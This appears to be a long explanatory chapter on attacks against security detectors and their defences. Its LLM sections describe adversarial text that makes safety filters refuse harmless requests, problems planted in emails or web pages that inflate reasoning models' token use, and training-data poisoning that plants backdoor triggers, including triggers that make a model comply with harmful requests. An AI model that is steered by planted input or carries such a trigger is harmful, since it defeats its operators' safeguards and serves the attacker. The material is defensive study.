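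Ranking alerts by expected harm doesn't depend on where the flood comes from. The company multiplies the probability that an alert is real by the damage if it is. An alert with a 2% chance of being a €200,000 payment fraud has an expected harm of €4,000, so it should come before one with a 60% chance of being a €500 nuisance, which has an expected harm of €300 (invented figures). But the attacker writes the messages, and will mention bank transfers if that moves an alert to the top. The ranking is harder to manipulate if it relies on facts the sender doesn't control, such as whether the recipient can authorise payments or has corresponded with this sender before. Even then, an unfamiliar kind of attack can rank so low that nobody looks at it.

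Random audits let a team estimate how many real alerts its ranking misses. Suppose the team reads the 2,250 highest-ranked alerts and spends its remaining 250 readings on a random sample of the other 9,699. If the ranking put 700 of the 950 real alerts in the top group, 250 are left in the remainder and the sample should contain about six. The kinds of attack in the sample may also show what is wrong with the ranking. But an audit of this size gives only a rough estimate. Even if the team found no real alerts in the sample, the remainder could still contain more than 100 at the usual 95% confidence level. Real alerts outside the sample would also remain unread.

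A company can test its analysts by planting harmless imitations of real attacks in the alert queue and counting how many they find. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes such a method for security operations centres. Its evaluation compares analysts who see fewer irrelevant alerts with analysts who see more. The hypothesis is that fewer irrelevant alerts help analysts identify attacks but don't affect how well they investigate them. The company has to label the imitations in its records so that nobody later mistakes them for real attacks.

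Keeping spare analysts is the simplest defence, but it scales worst. Reading all 11,949 alerts would take almost five times the present team. The attacker can add another 10,000 messages with little effort, and the company would need four more teams of the same size to read them. Tedesco and Aickelin also point out that analysts' output grows at best in proportion to their number, because people doing complex work have to coordinate. A modest reserve is still worth having, because it can let analysts keep up with the most dangerous alerts for the first few hours while somebody works out how to group the rest.

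The company should also mark the verdicts that analysts reach during a flood, in case someone later wants to use them as training labels.

### Telling a flood from a fault

A sudden rise in false alarms can come from a change to the detector rather than an attack. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) studied a neural network that detects attacks on small internet-connected devices. Engineers often shrink such networks by pruning, which sets most of the weights to zero. Before pruning, the detector flagged 28.6% of harmless traffic as an attack. After Biswas removed 80% of the weights from every layer and trained the rest a little further, it flagged 56.3%. These figures are averages over five separately trained versions. Some pruned versions flagged more than four-fifths of harmless traffic, while others stayed near the original rate.

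The cause was a very small first layer. Pruning left 38 of its 192 weights and disconnected almost half of its filters (the units that read the input) from the input. The further training then left the network with wrong averages for rescaling its internal signals. Recomputing those averages from unlabelled training data, without changing any weights, lowered the false-alarm rate to 33.3%. Leaving the first layer unpruned kept the rate at 30.8%.

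An engineer who tested only for missed attacks would not have noticed the fault. In one comparison, the share of harmless traffic that the detector flagged rose from 32.1% to 82.1%, yet a standard score for separating attacks from harmless traffic improved slightly, from 0.969 to 0.972. These rates come from a research dataset and are far too high to apply to the invented filter, whose false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Biswas measured only the detector's classifications and describes the effect on operators as a hypothesis. Still, the study shows that a routine change can double the number of false alarms.

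The company can tell the two situations apart with two tests, which require a stored collection of ordinary harmless mail and a copy of the filter's previous version.

| | Stored harmless mail through today's filter | Today's mail through the previous filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flood or other change in the mail | Usual number of alerts | Unusually many alerts |
| Fault in the new filter | Unusually many alerts | Usual number of alerts |

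Suppose the collection holds 100,000 harmless messages and the filter normally flags 100 of them. If it still flags about 100, it is treating ordinary mail as before, and the extra alerts probably come from a change in the incoming messages. If it now flags 1,100, something has changed in the filter or in the software that prepares messages for it. The previous filter needs its own copy of that software, because a fault in a shared copy would affect both versions and look like a flood.

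Other records can help distinguish a fault from a flood. A fault usually begins with a new release, a changed threshold or a software update, and affects mail from senders the company has dealt with for years. A flood is more likely to involve new senders or many variations on a few messages. Neither sign is conclusive, since an attacker may strike on the day of an update, and a harmless advertising campaign can produce the same pattern as a flood. If both tests show unusually many alerts, the company may have a fault and a flood at once.

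The tests also don't show whether a failure was an accident or sabotage. If a filter starts flagging the stored mail right after retraining, it may have a technical fault like the one Biswas found, or somebody may have corrupted its training examples.

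## Limiting the damage from automatic blocking and costly inputs

Some detectors act on their own alerts. A network filter drops the packets it flags, an antivirus program quarantines suspect files, and a mail filter may reject a message before anyone has read it. An attacker can therefore do damage without exhausting an analyst, by making the detector flag something its owner needs.

### Allergy attacks on signature generators

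Autograph, the worm-blocking system described earlier, is a signature generator. These programs extract a recurring pattern, such as a run of bytes, from suspicious network traffic, and a firewall then drops everything that matches it. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) coined the term "allergy attack" for tricking a signature generator into blocking legitimate traffic.

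Chung and Mok tested the attack on Autograph with two attacking machines and requests for three pages of a university website. Autograph keeps a list of content that must never become a signature, and they put all three requests on it, along with five similar ones. The attack still produced at least one blocking signature in eight or more of every ten rounds, at every setting where it could work. The list contained the pieces Autograph normally cuts a request into, but the attack used fragments that made Autograph cut in other places.

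The experiment was easier than a real attack in one respect, because Autograph received only the attackers' traffic, without the background traffic of a live network. The signatures also mostly matched requests from Internet Explorer, the browser that had generated the original requests.

Chung and Mok traced the weakness to generators that, like Autograph, ignore what the bytes do. They judged that another system, Vigilante, was not vulnerable because it derives its filter from the steps an input uses to take over a program. The invented company can apply the same idea by blocking the destination of a malicious link or the exact contents of a malicious attachment, whereas a rule based on layout or wording could also match a supplier's invoices.

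Testing each new rule on stored normal traffic is an obvious precaution, but it misses attacks aimed at traffic that doesn't exist yet. If an attacker targets web addresses containing next month's dates, for example, the resulting signature will match nothing in the store. *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (Chung and Mok, 2007) describes two attacks that such a test cannot stop. It reports that, against two other generators, the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

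The test is still worth running, since it catches crude attempts. The company can also let a new rule raise alerts for a few days before it blocks anything, though some real attacks will get through in the meantime. Every rule, like every exception, should have an expiry date, so that a bad signature stops blocking even if nobody removes it. Chung and Mok doubted that administrators would approve every signature by hand, and expected them to switch the generator off instead. It seems more realistic to ask for approval only when a rule would block mail from established correspondents.

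### The antivirus allegations of 2015

iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* carries an August 2015 Reuters report in which two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, of sabotaging its rivals for over a decade. They said engineers inserted bad code into copies of common software and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal, a service that shares suspicious files among security companies. A rival's product might then also flag the clean original, because it looked so similar, and disable it on customers' computers. The former employees named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets.

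Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said bad files from an unknown source had caused false positives in its own products in 2012. Later that month, Reuters described 2009 emails in which company co-founder Eugene Kaspersky apparently urged staff to use false positives against AVG. The report, published in The Moscow Times as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, acknowledges that the emails do not confirm that an attack took place. In a second statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) said the emails "may not be legitimate".

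There is better evidence that somebody carried out such attacks. In March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer code, and the company's research director took about six hours to work out that someone had put bad code into a legitimate file. His team eventually found thousands of altered files. AVG's former technology chief said bad samples came in waves, usually four waves a year, for about four years. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer case, and Microsoft's research director told his staff not to look for the culprit.

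Two experiments help explain why the method could work. In 2010 Kaspersky Lab told VirusTotal that it considered some harmless files malicious (10 files according to Reuters, 20 according to Kaspersky Lab). Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous. Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, sent a testing laboratory two clean, slightly modified files and said they were harmless. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that seven products flagged them at first and half of all products did a week later. Sharov blamed companies that copy each other's verdicts, though he said it wasn't clear to him that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked anyone.

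Sharov proposed that each company analyse every file itself. Readers objected in the comments that no company could do this with more than 100,000 new samples a day. Some sharing is probably unavoidable, but a buyer can ask where the verdicts come from. If the invented company blocks a message whenever three of five reputation services flag it, and all three copy the same source, it is relying on a single verdict.

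### Safety filters that refuse harmless requests

Many services based on language models screen requests with a separate safety filter or use a model trained to refuse unsafe ones. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tried to make both kinds of safeguard reject harmless requests. Their targets included Llama Guard 3, a filter whose parameters anyone can download, and two models behind ChatGPT.

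In most of the attacks, the attacker adds a short text to the victim's requests, for instance by tampering with a template that the victim's software attaches to each one. In the others, the attacker corrupts the examples used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. (The next section explains how bad examples change a model.)

| What the attacker needs | Target | Harmless requests refused |
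|---|---|---|
| The filter's parameters, and text in the victim's requests | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% |
| Queries to the target, and text in the victim's requests | Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% |
| | GPT-4o | 15.5% |
| 10 bad fine-tuning examples | GPT-3.5 | 57.4% |
| | GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| 20 bad fine-tuning examples, and a trigger phrase in the victim's requests | GPT-3.5 | 77.8% |
| | GPT-4o | 12.5% |

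For the first figure, the inserted text was about 30 characters long, contained only English words and came at the end of the request. The attack succeeded 83.5% of the time when the text was placed at random positions and not limited to English words. The paper's introduction rounds the 77.8% to 78% and attributes it to 20 examples. That result also depended on the trigger phrase, so the attacker needed access to both the fine-tuning data and the users' requests.

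GPT-4o resisted much better than GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning protects it, but they did not test that explanation. All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

An attacker who can edit a victim's templates could also do much cruder damage, such as shutting down the victim's software, but the researchers argue that this attack is stealthier. That is plausible, because a user whose requests fail will probably blame the filter. Since the attack depends on edited templates, the easiest defence is to inspect them. Two defences that modify the filter's input or prompt stopped some attacks, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of safe ones.

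Outsiders can insert text more easily through email, because replies usually quote the message they answer. If the invented company screened outgoing email with such a filter, a stranger's text could reach the filter inside an employee's legitimate reply. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this case. The company could reduce the risk by scoring quoted text separately from new text.

### When automatic blocking pays

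Whether to block without review depends on precision and on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that the invented filter rejects flagged messages outright, that a missed attack costs 50 on average, and that a wrong block costs 10 (invented units, like all the figures below). If *p* is the probability that a flagged message is malicious, delivering it costs 50*p* on average and blocking it costs 10(1 − *p*). Blocking is cheaper when

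$$50p > 10(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{10}{10+50} \approx 16.7\%$$

On an ordinary day the filter's precision is 49%, so blocking is clearly worthwhile. But an attacker could send malware in messages that imitate a large supplier's invoices, and the company's software could respond with a rule that also matches the real invoices. The filter would then flag 4,000 legitimate supplier messages a day on top of the usual 1,949 messages, and precision would fall to 950 out of 5,949, or 16.0%.

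| Invented day | Malicious messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Precision | Cost of wrong blocks | Cost of delivering everything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 999 | 48.7% | 9,990 | 47,500 |
| Supplier flagged, no cap | 950 | 4,999 | 16.0% | 49,990 | 47,500 |
| Supplier flagged, cap of 100 | 950 | 1,099 | 46.4% | 10,990 | 47,500 |

Without a cap, blocking all flagged mail would lose the company 2,490 a day compared with delivering it. But delivering everything would be almost as expensive, and the company doesn't have to treat all flagged mail alike. The other 1,949 messages are still worth blocking.

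The last row shows a cap of 100 unreviewed blocks per sender per day. After 100 blocks, the filter delivers further flagged messages from that sender until an analyst reviews a sample of the blocked ones. The supplier loses 100 messages instead of 4,000, and the cost of wrong blocks falls by 39,000. This assumes that no other sender reaches the cap and that none of the 3,900 additional messages delivered is malicious.

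An attacker who takes over one of the supplier's mail accounts can make that second assumption false. Once the supplier's own invoices have used up the allowance, everything the attacker sends from the account gets through, even if the filter flags it. Each malicious message costs 50, so 780 would cancel the day's saving. If the invoices weren't already triggering the filter, the attacker could use up the allowance by sending 100 decoys first. The cap also does nothing against an attacker who gets 100 messages flagged from each of 40 suppliers.

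The company can narrow the first gap by briefly holding the surplus while an analyst reads 100 messages chosen at random. If none is malicious, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the surplus is malicious, far below 16.7%, and can release it. The sampling has to continue through the day, or the attacker will wait for the release. The company can narrow the second gap by counting blocks per rule as well as per sender, so that a single faulty rule that hits 40 suppliers quickly reaches its own cap.

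The threshold also depends on how much harm a blocked invoice and a missed attack each do, which the company can only estimate. If they did equal harm, the threshold would be 50%, and the ordinary filter would fall just short of it.

### Inputs that consume computation

An attacker can also disable a detector by sending it inputs that take too much computation. In 2020 Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to maximise the energy a neural network uses or the time it takes to answer. Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, have made the problem worse because the number of steps varies greatly from one input to another. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these models may produce long and repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2 + 3.

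In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who never contacts the model's user but plants an irrelevant problem in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model uses tokens working on that problem before it answers the user's question correctly. Reasoning tokens rose by factors of 13, 46 and 12 on three sets of questions, and by a factor of up to 17 for coding agents, which write and run programs. Users see nothing wrong with the answer, and services often hide the reasoning. If users pay a flat fee, the application's operator pays for the extra tokens.

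A filter that looks for difficult material would not reliably catch these inputs. Kumar and colleagues found that one type of simple puzzle made the models use over twice as many tokens as problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad did. They also report that existing defences were largely ineffective or made the models worse at their tasks.

Other attacks put a problem that requires long reasoning directly in the request. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports an average of about 19,000 reasoning tokens with its most effective prompts, compared with about 1,200 and 4,300 for two sets of ordinary questions and about 12,300 for problems from a mathematics competition. An honest user may submit a problem that takes nearly as many tokens, so an operator can't treat high token use as proof of an attack.

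Some attackers tamper with a model before anyone deploys it. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a hidden trigger that an attacker can later activate remotely to keep the model reasoning. The attack works only if the operator unknowingly installs the altered model, so checking where a model came from is a defence. That check doesn't help against compute-heavy requests or planted problems, which work on an unaltered model.

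### Time limits and cost caps

A limit on tokens or time per input works even if the defender can't identify the attacker. Suppose the invented filter sends 5,000 uncertain messages a day to a reasoning model, which spends 1,000 tokens and 20 seconds on each. The company rents enough capacity to process two messages at once, or 172,800 seconds of processing a day, and normally uses 100,000. If an attacker adds 10% more messages, 500 a day, that take 20,000 tokens and 400 seconds each, the daily work triples to 300,000 seconds and the queue keeps growing.

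With a limit of 4,000 tokens, or 80 seconds, the same 500 messages add only 40,000 seconds, and the total of 140,000 fits. The attacker now needs more than 910 messages a day to overload the model, up from 182, so the company still has to limit how many messages each sender can put through the slow check. It should base the token limit on records of its own mail, because a limit that is too low cuts off the model's work on legitimate messages that need more thought. Kumar and colleagues note that a user who hits such a limit may pay for an incomplete or empty answer. The time limit should start when the model begins work on a message, or harmless messages will time out while they wait behind the attacker's.

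A cap on total spending protects the budget but lets an attacker switch off the check. Once the day's money is spent, every later message arrives unchecked or not at all. The company could reserve part of the budget for established correspondents and spread the rest over the day, so that a flood at 9 a.m. doesn't leave the afternoon unprotected.

### Failing open or failing closed

Every limit creates cases in which the check returns no verdict. The system can then fail open, letting the input through, or fail closed, blocking it. The blocking rule applies here too, except that *p* is now the share of malicious messages among those without a verdict.

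If the whole hypothetical filter breaks down by accident, 0.1% of messages are malicious, as in ordinary mail. Delivering a message then costs 0.05 on average and blocking it costs 9.99, so the filter should fail open. For messages that could authorise a large payment, a missed attack might cost 50,000 instead of 50. The threshold for blocking then drops to 0.02%, which is below the 0.1% share of malicious mail, so the filter should fail closed.

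An attacker who can cause the failure also changes *p*. If the filter fails open, the attacker can overload it and then send the malicious messages, which will make up much more than 0.1% of the unchecked mail. If it fails closed, the overload stops the company's mail. Neither setting is safe for all messages, so the company does better to separate those that exceeded the limit from those that were waiting. A message that used up its 4,000 tokens is more suspicious and should go to quarantine. The messages queued behind it are no more suspicious than usual and can go through a simpler filter that uses little computation.

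An attacker could exploit this arrangement by planting a computationally demanding problem in a thread. If employees then quoted the thread, their replies would be quarantined. An analyst should be able to release such messages in bulk.

Mail has an advantage over network traffic because a company can often remove a message from an inbox after delivery. The filter should log every message it delivers without the full check and examine it again once capacity returns. Employees may have opened some of these messages by then, so the log should also show who received each one.

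## How wrong examples change a retrained model

A filter that never changes gradually gets worse, because suppliers adopt new invoice layouts and fraudsters invent new stories. The invented company therefore retrains every month on recent mail, so anyone who wrote or labelled some of that mail has a little influence over the next version without having to break into anything. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that an attacker usually can't reach an existing training database but may be able to supply new data. Security companies, for example, collect malware samples from public repositories and from honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks).

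Changing the rule for choosing training examples may not keep the attacker's examples out. Nelson and colleagues consider several rules for a spam filter. If the company trains on all its mail, the attacker's messages are included. If staff label a training set by hand, they will correctly label the attacker's messages as spam, and the messages will still be included. If the company trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

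### Wrong labels and misleading inputs

Suppose an intruder takes over an employee's account and reports a supplier's genuine invoice as malicious. A careful analyst who reread the message would correct the label. In the clean-label poisoning mentioned earlier, the labels are already correct, so rereading the messages would reveal no labeling errors. For example, an outsider sends an obvious fraud that also mentions the supplier's products. An analyst rightly labels it malicious, and the filter may learn to treat the product names as signs of fraud.

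The damage can be broad or narrow. If the retrained filter blocks a third of ordinary mail, employees will complain the same morning. If it blocks only the 40 messages a day that one supplier sends, its daily false positives rise from 999 to 1,039 and its false-positive rate from 0.100% to 0.104% (invented figures), which nobody would notice in a monthly report. The narrowest change is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

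### How far added points can move an average

Kloft and Laskov worked out how much damage an attacker can do to one of the simplest learning detectors. The detector converts each input into a point in feature space, stores the average *c* of *n* past points, and accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed distance *r* of that average. Each accepted point then changes the average.

Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful input at a distance of 3*r* from the centre. The detector would reject it now, so the attacker first has to move the centre 2*r* towards it by sending points that the detector accepts. The most effective point lies exactly *r* from the current centre, in the direction of the harmful input.

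If all earlier points keep their weight, the *k*th added point is one of *n* + *k*, so it moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + *k*). After *i* such points the total shift is

$$r\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \le r\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/*x* between *n* and *n* + *i*. For a shift of 2*r* the attacker needs about *n*(e² − 1) points, or 6,400 if *n* is 1,000. A shift of 3*r* takes about 19,000. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance, which helps the defender.

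A detector that keeps every point also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data. Kloft and Laskov therefore considered a detector with a fixed window, which keeps the total weight at *n* by discarding a point for each one it adds. In the version easiest to analyse, the discarded point equals the current average. Each attack point then moves the centre by *r*/*n*, however many came before it, so *i* points move it by *r·i*/*n*. The attacker now needs only 2,000 points to move the centre by 2*r*.

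Discarding a random stored point gives the same result on average. Discarding the oldest point, which is what most people mean by a moving window, lets the attacker make faster progress at the start. Kloft and Laskov's update formula implies this, although they treat the rule as essentially equivalent. The oldest points are honest ones near the original centre, so each replacement also removes a point that was holding the centre back. If the honest points average out at the original centre, the centre has shifted by 1.72*r* after 1,000 attack points and by 2*r* after about 1,160.

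| What happens to earlier points (*n* = 1,000) | Shift after *i* attack points | Points needed for 2*r* |
|---|---|---|
| All keep their weight | At most *r* ln(1 + *i*/*n*) | About 6,400 |
| Detector discards the average | *r·i*/*n* | 2,000 |
| Detector discards a random point | *r·i*/*n* on average | About 2,000 |
| Detector discards the oldest point | *r*((1 + 1/*n*)<sup>*i*</sup> − 1) on average, for the first *n* points | About 1,160 |

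Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored point nearest to the new one, which should preserve some variety. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and faster with more features. They found roughly the same pattern with real web requests and 20 kinds of attack.

All these figures assume that the attacker knows the current centre, can build an input for any point in feature space, and supplies every new point. The first assumption is reasonable for a network detector, since someone who can watch the same traffic can compute nearly the same average, but an outside sender would find it harder to reconstruct the average of the invented company's mail. The second assumption also favours the attacker, because finding a web request that matches a given set of features is computationally hard, and the approximations Kloft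 and Laskov used could produce very long, conspicuous requests.

The third assumption matters most. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies only a share ν of the new points, and that the honest ones still average out at the original centre. Once the centre has settled at a distance *d*, honest points contribute 0 to the average and attack points contribute *d* + *r*. So *d* = ν(*d* + *r*), which gives

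$$d = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

Kloft and Laskov prove that the attacker's share of the new points limits the expected shift of the centre, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the new points can move the centre by at most 0.053*r* on average. With 30%, the limit is 0.43*r*, and a shift of 2*r* would take more than two-thirds of the new points.

This calculation also assumes that the detector goes on accepting every honest point while the centre moves. In practice some honest points would fall outside the shifted boundary, and the attacker's share of what the detector learns would rise. Kloft and Laskov deal with this by having the operator stop the learning and restore a safe version whenever the false-positive rate exceeds a limit α. The bound becomes

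$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}\,r$$

With ν at 5% and α at 0.1%, that is 0.054*r*, hardly more than before. So watching for false positives gives the defender most of the benefit of the stronger assumption. But an outside sender can increase ν by sending more mail, so the invented company gets this protection only if it limits how much of the training data can come from one source.

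### A limit that applies to every learning procedure

A better learning procedure can help only up to a limit. Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed in 1993 that if the share of malicious training examples reaches ε/(1 + ε), no procedure can guarantee an error rate below ε for every possible true rule and every mix of inputs.

The reasoning is easier to follow with an example. Suppose that a share ε of honest mail is of one new kind, say invoices in an unfamiliar format, and that nothing else tells the program whether such messages are harmless. The attacker controls a share β of the training examples. Honest examples of the new kind then make up ε(1 − β) of the training set. If the attacker adds the same number with the opposite label, so that

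$$\beta = \varepsilon(1-\beta), \quad \text{or} \quad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

the program sees equal numbers of both labels. It would see exactly the same data if the invoices were malicious and the attacker were labelling them harmless. Whichever answer it learns is wrong in one of the two cases, and the error then affects a share ε of honest mail.

For small ε, the limit is almost equal to ε. To guarantee an overall error rate of 0.1%, roughly the invented filter's current rate, the company would have to keep malicious examples below about 100 in a training set of 100,000. If its data supplier, who provides 30% of the examples, turned malicious, no procedure could guarantee an error rate below 43%.

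These numbers don't predict what a typical attack will do. The attacker in the proof knows the true rule, chooses both inputs and labels, and concentrates on messages about which the program has no other evidence. Someone who sends mail from outside has few of these advantages and may cause much less damage. But the theorem is about the best possible procedure, and a particular program can do far worse. When 1% of the training examples are malicious, the formula gives an unavoidable error of about 1%, whereas SpamBayes, the spam filter described earlier, misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

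The overall error rate is also a poor measure of a targeted attack. An attack that gets the filter to pass a single fraudulent payment request can leave that rate almost unchanged.

### How SpamBayes learned to distrust ordinary words

Nelson and colleagues trained the SpamBayes filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the energy company Enron's mail. They then added attack messages containing a great many ordinary words, retrained the filter, and tested it on legitimate mail it had not seen. The attacker could write the body of each message but not choose its headers, and every attack message went into the training set correctly labelled as spam.

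SpamBayes bases the score of a word *w* on how common the word is in spam and in legitimate mail:

$$P(w) = \frac{q_S(w)}{q_S(w) + q_H(w)}$$

Here *q<sub>S</sub>*(*w*) is the share of spam training messages that contain the word, and *q<sub>H</sub>*(*w*) is the share of legitimate ones that do. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, which the example below leaves out.)

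Suppose that a supplier's product name occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages (invented counts), which gives it a score of 0.09. After 101 attack messages that contain the name are added, it occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. The attack messages are only 1% of the training set, but they outnumber the honest messages that contain the name. The same attack hardly changes the score of a very common word. If the word occurs in 4,500 legitimate messages and 4,000 spam messages, its score rises from 0.471 to 0.472.

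The attack raises the spam scores of many words that appear in legitimate messages, so the total scores of those messages rise too. With 101 attack messages that used vocabulary from internet discussion groups, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary was less effective because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

The well-known figure of 1% understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 of them, or 2% of the training messages, contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, so the attacker had written about 86% of the text in the training set. A company that checked the length of its training messages would have noticed, though the researchers expect that an attack with fewer words would be harder to detect.

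Their focused attack was narrower, aimed at a particular future message such as a competitor's bid. The attacker knows something about that message and sends spam containing words likely to occur in it. SpamBayes started with 5,000 messages, and the researchers picked 20 legitimate messages as targets. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 messages as 16% of the training set, but it is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. This attack is also harder to filter out of the training data, as the next section explains.

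It is unclear whether spammers have tried this deliberately. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reproduces real emails that look like these attacks. They contain no advertisement, and several are full of rare words that a filter would probably learn to associate with spam. But the senders may have had another purpose, such as getting around a rule in some other filter.

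### Poisoning a network detector slowly

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) attacks a detector that learns from unlabelled data. The detector monitors traffic volume on the links of a backbone network for sudden surges, such as those in a denial-of-service attack. Each week it relearns what normal traffic looks like using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the data vary most. It treats variation along those directions as normal and raises an alert if too much of the traffic remains unexplained.

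An attacker who plans to flood a victim along one route through the network can prepare by sending intermittent extra traffic along that route during the training week. This makes traffic on the route vary more. PCA models normal traffic using the patterns that vary most, so the retrained model counts more of the variation along that route as normal. When the real attack comes a week later, the surge looks more like an ordinary fluctuation.

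The researchers tested this on recorded traffic from Abilene, the American research network, with 2,016 measurements a week for each of 144 routes. They simulated a surge on every route at every measurement time and counted how many the detector missed. According to an earlier abstract by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, the detector missed 4% of the surges after training on clean data. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic along the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. This attacker knew only the traffic at the point where it entered the network. An attacker who could see every link and knew future traffic could raise the rate to 38% by adding the same 10%, but Rubinstein and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic.

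A patient attacker can start with less extra traffic. The detector removes whatever it flags from the next week's training data, but any extra traffic it fails to flag stays in. The next model therefore accepts slightly more traffic as normal, so the attacker can send slightly more. In the 2008 work, increasing the volume by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of avoiding detection. Nelson compared weekly increases of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster schedules substantially raised the share of missed attacks within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

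The 2009 paper tested the gradual attack on synthetic traffic modelled on one real week, because the six months of real recordings varied so much that the detector didn't work consistently from week to week even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady traffic should be an easy case, so a failure there is more worrying. That seems fair, but the experiment can't show how well slow poisoning works when honest traffic is also changing.

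Their alternative detector, ANTIDOTE, measures variation by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median (multiplied by a constant). Ordinary PCA uses the variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. For five daily traffic counts of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median distance is 1. If an attacker changes the last count to 200, the standard deviation rises to 45, but the median distance stays at 1. ANTIDOTE also sets its alert threshold from medians, so extreme values can't easily raise it.

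On clean data, the two detectors performed about equally well. After poisoning with 10% extra traffic, the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms became much worse for the ordinary detector but only slightly worse for ANTIDOTE. With more poisoning, the ordinary detector's performance approached random guessing. Letting PCA use more directions, a simpler remedy, had not helped. However, the attacks in these tests exploited the weakness of variance, so they provide less evidence about an attacker who designs the extra traffic to exploit medians.

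Some other detectors seem naturally resistant to poisoning. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal inputs and flags those it reproduces badly. The autoencoder kept learning from physical measurements in SWaT, a dataset from a water-treatment test plant. The researchers tried to poison it so that it would miss each of the ten relevant attacks in the dataset, and failed each time. They suggest that neural detectors for physical systems may be more robust than malware detectors or image classifiers. One dataset isn't enough to establish that, but the result shows that a detector can keep learning without being easy to poison.

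### 250 documents in a language model

If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of a large language model's training data, the amount of text needed could make the attack impractical. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, even 0.1% is 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of bad documents needed grows with the training set.

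The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models received proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

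The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to refuse harmful requests. Their bad examples taught the model to comply whenever the request contained a trigger. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of bad examples required. They obtained similar results with GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The models still behaved normally without the trigger, so a standard test would not have revealed the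 change. (The poisoned safety filter described earlier, with its trigger phrase, is an attack of this kind.)

A third experiment comes closest to continual retraining. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on a mixture of clean and bad text, so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. Again, the number of bad examples mattered much more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. When the researchers then trained the model on clean text only, the backdoor gradually weakened. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the bad examples, but with only three such runs they drew no conclusion about the cause.

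The number 250 was found only for one simple behaviour in models of a certain range of sizes, and more complicated behaviours may need more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. The models are also small by current standards, so the claim that the number stays constant for much larger ones is an extrapolation.

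### Whether the count or the share matters

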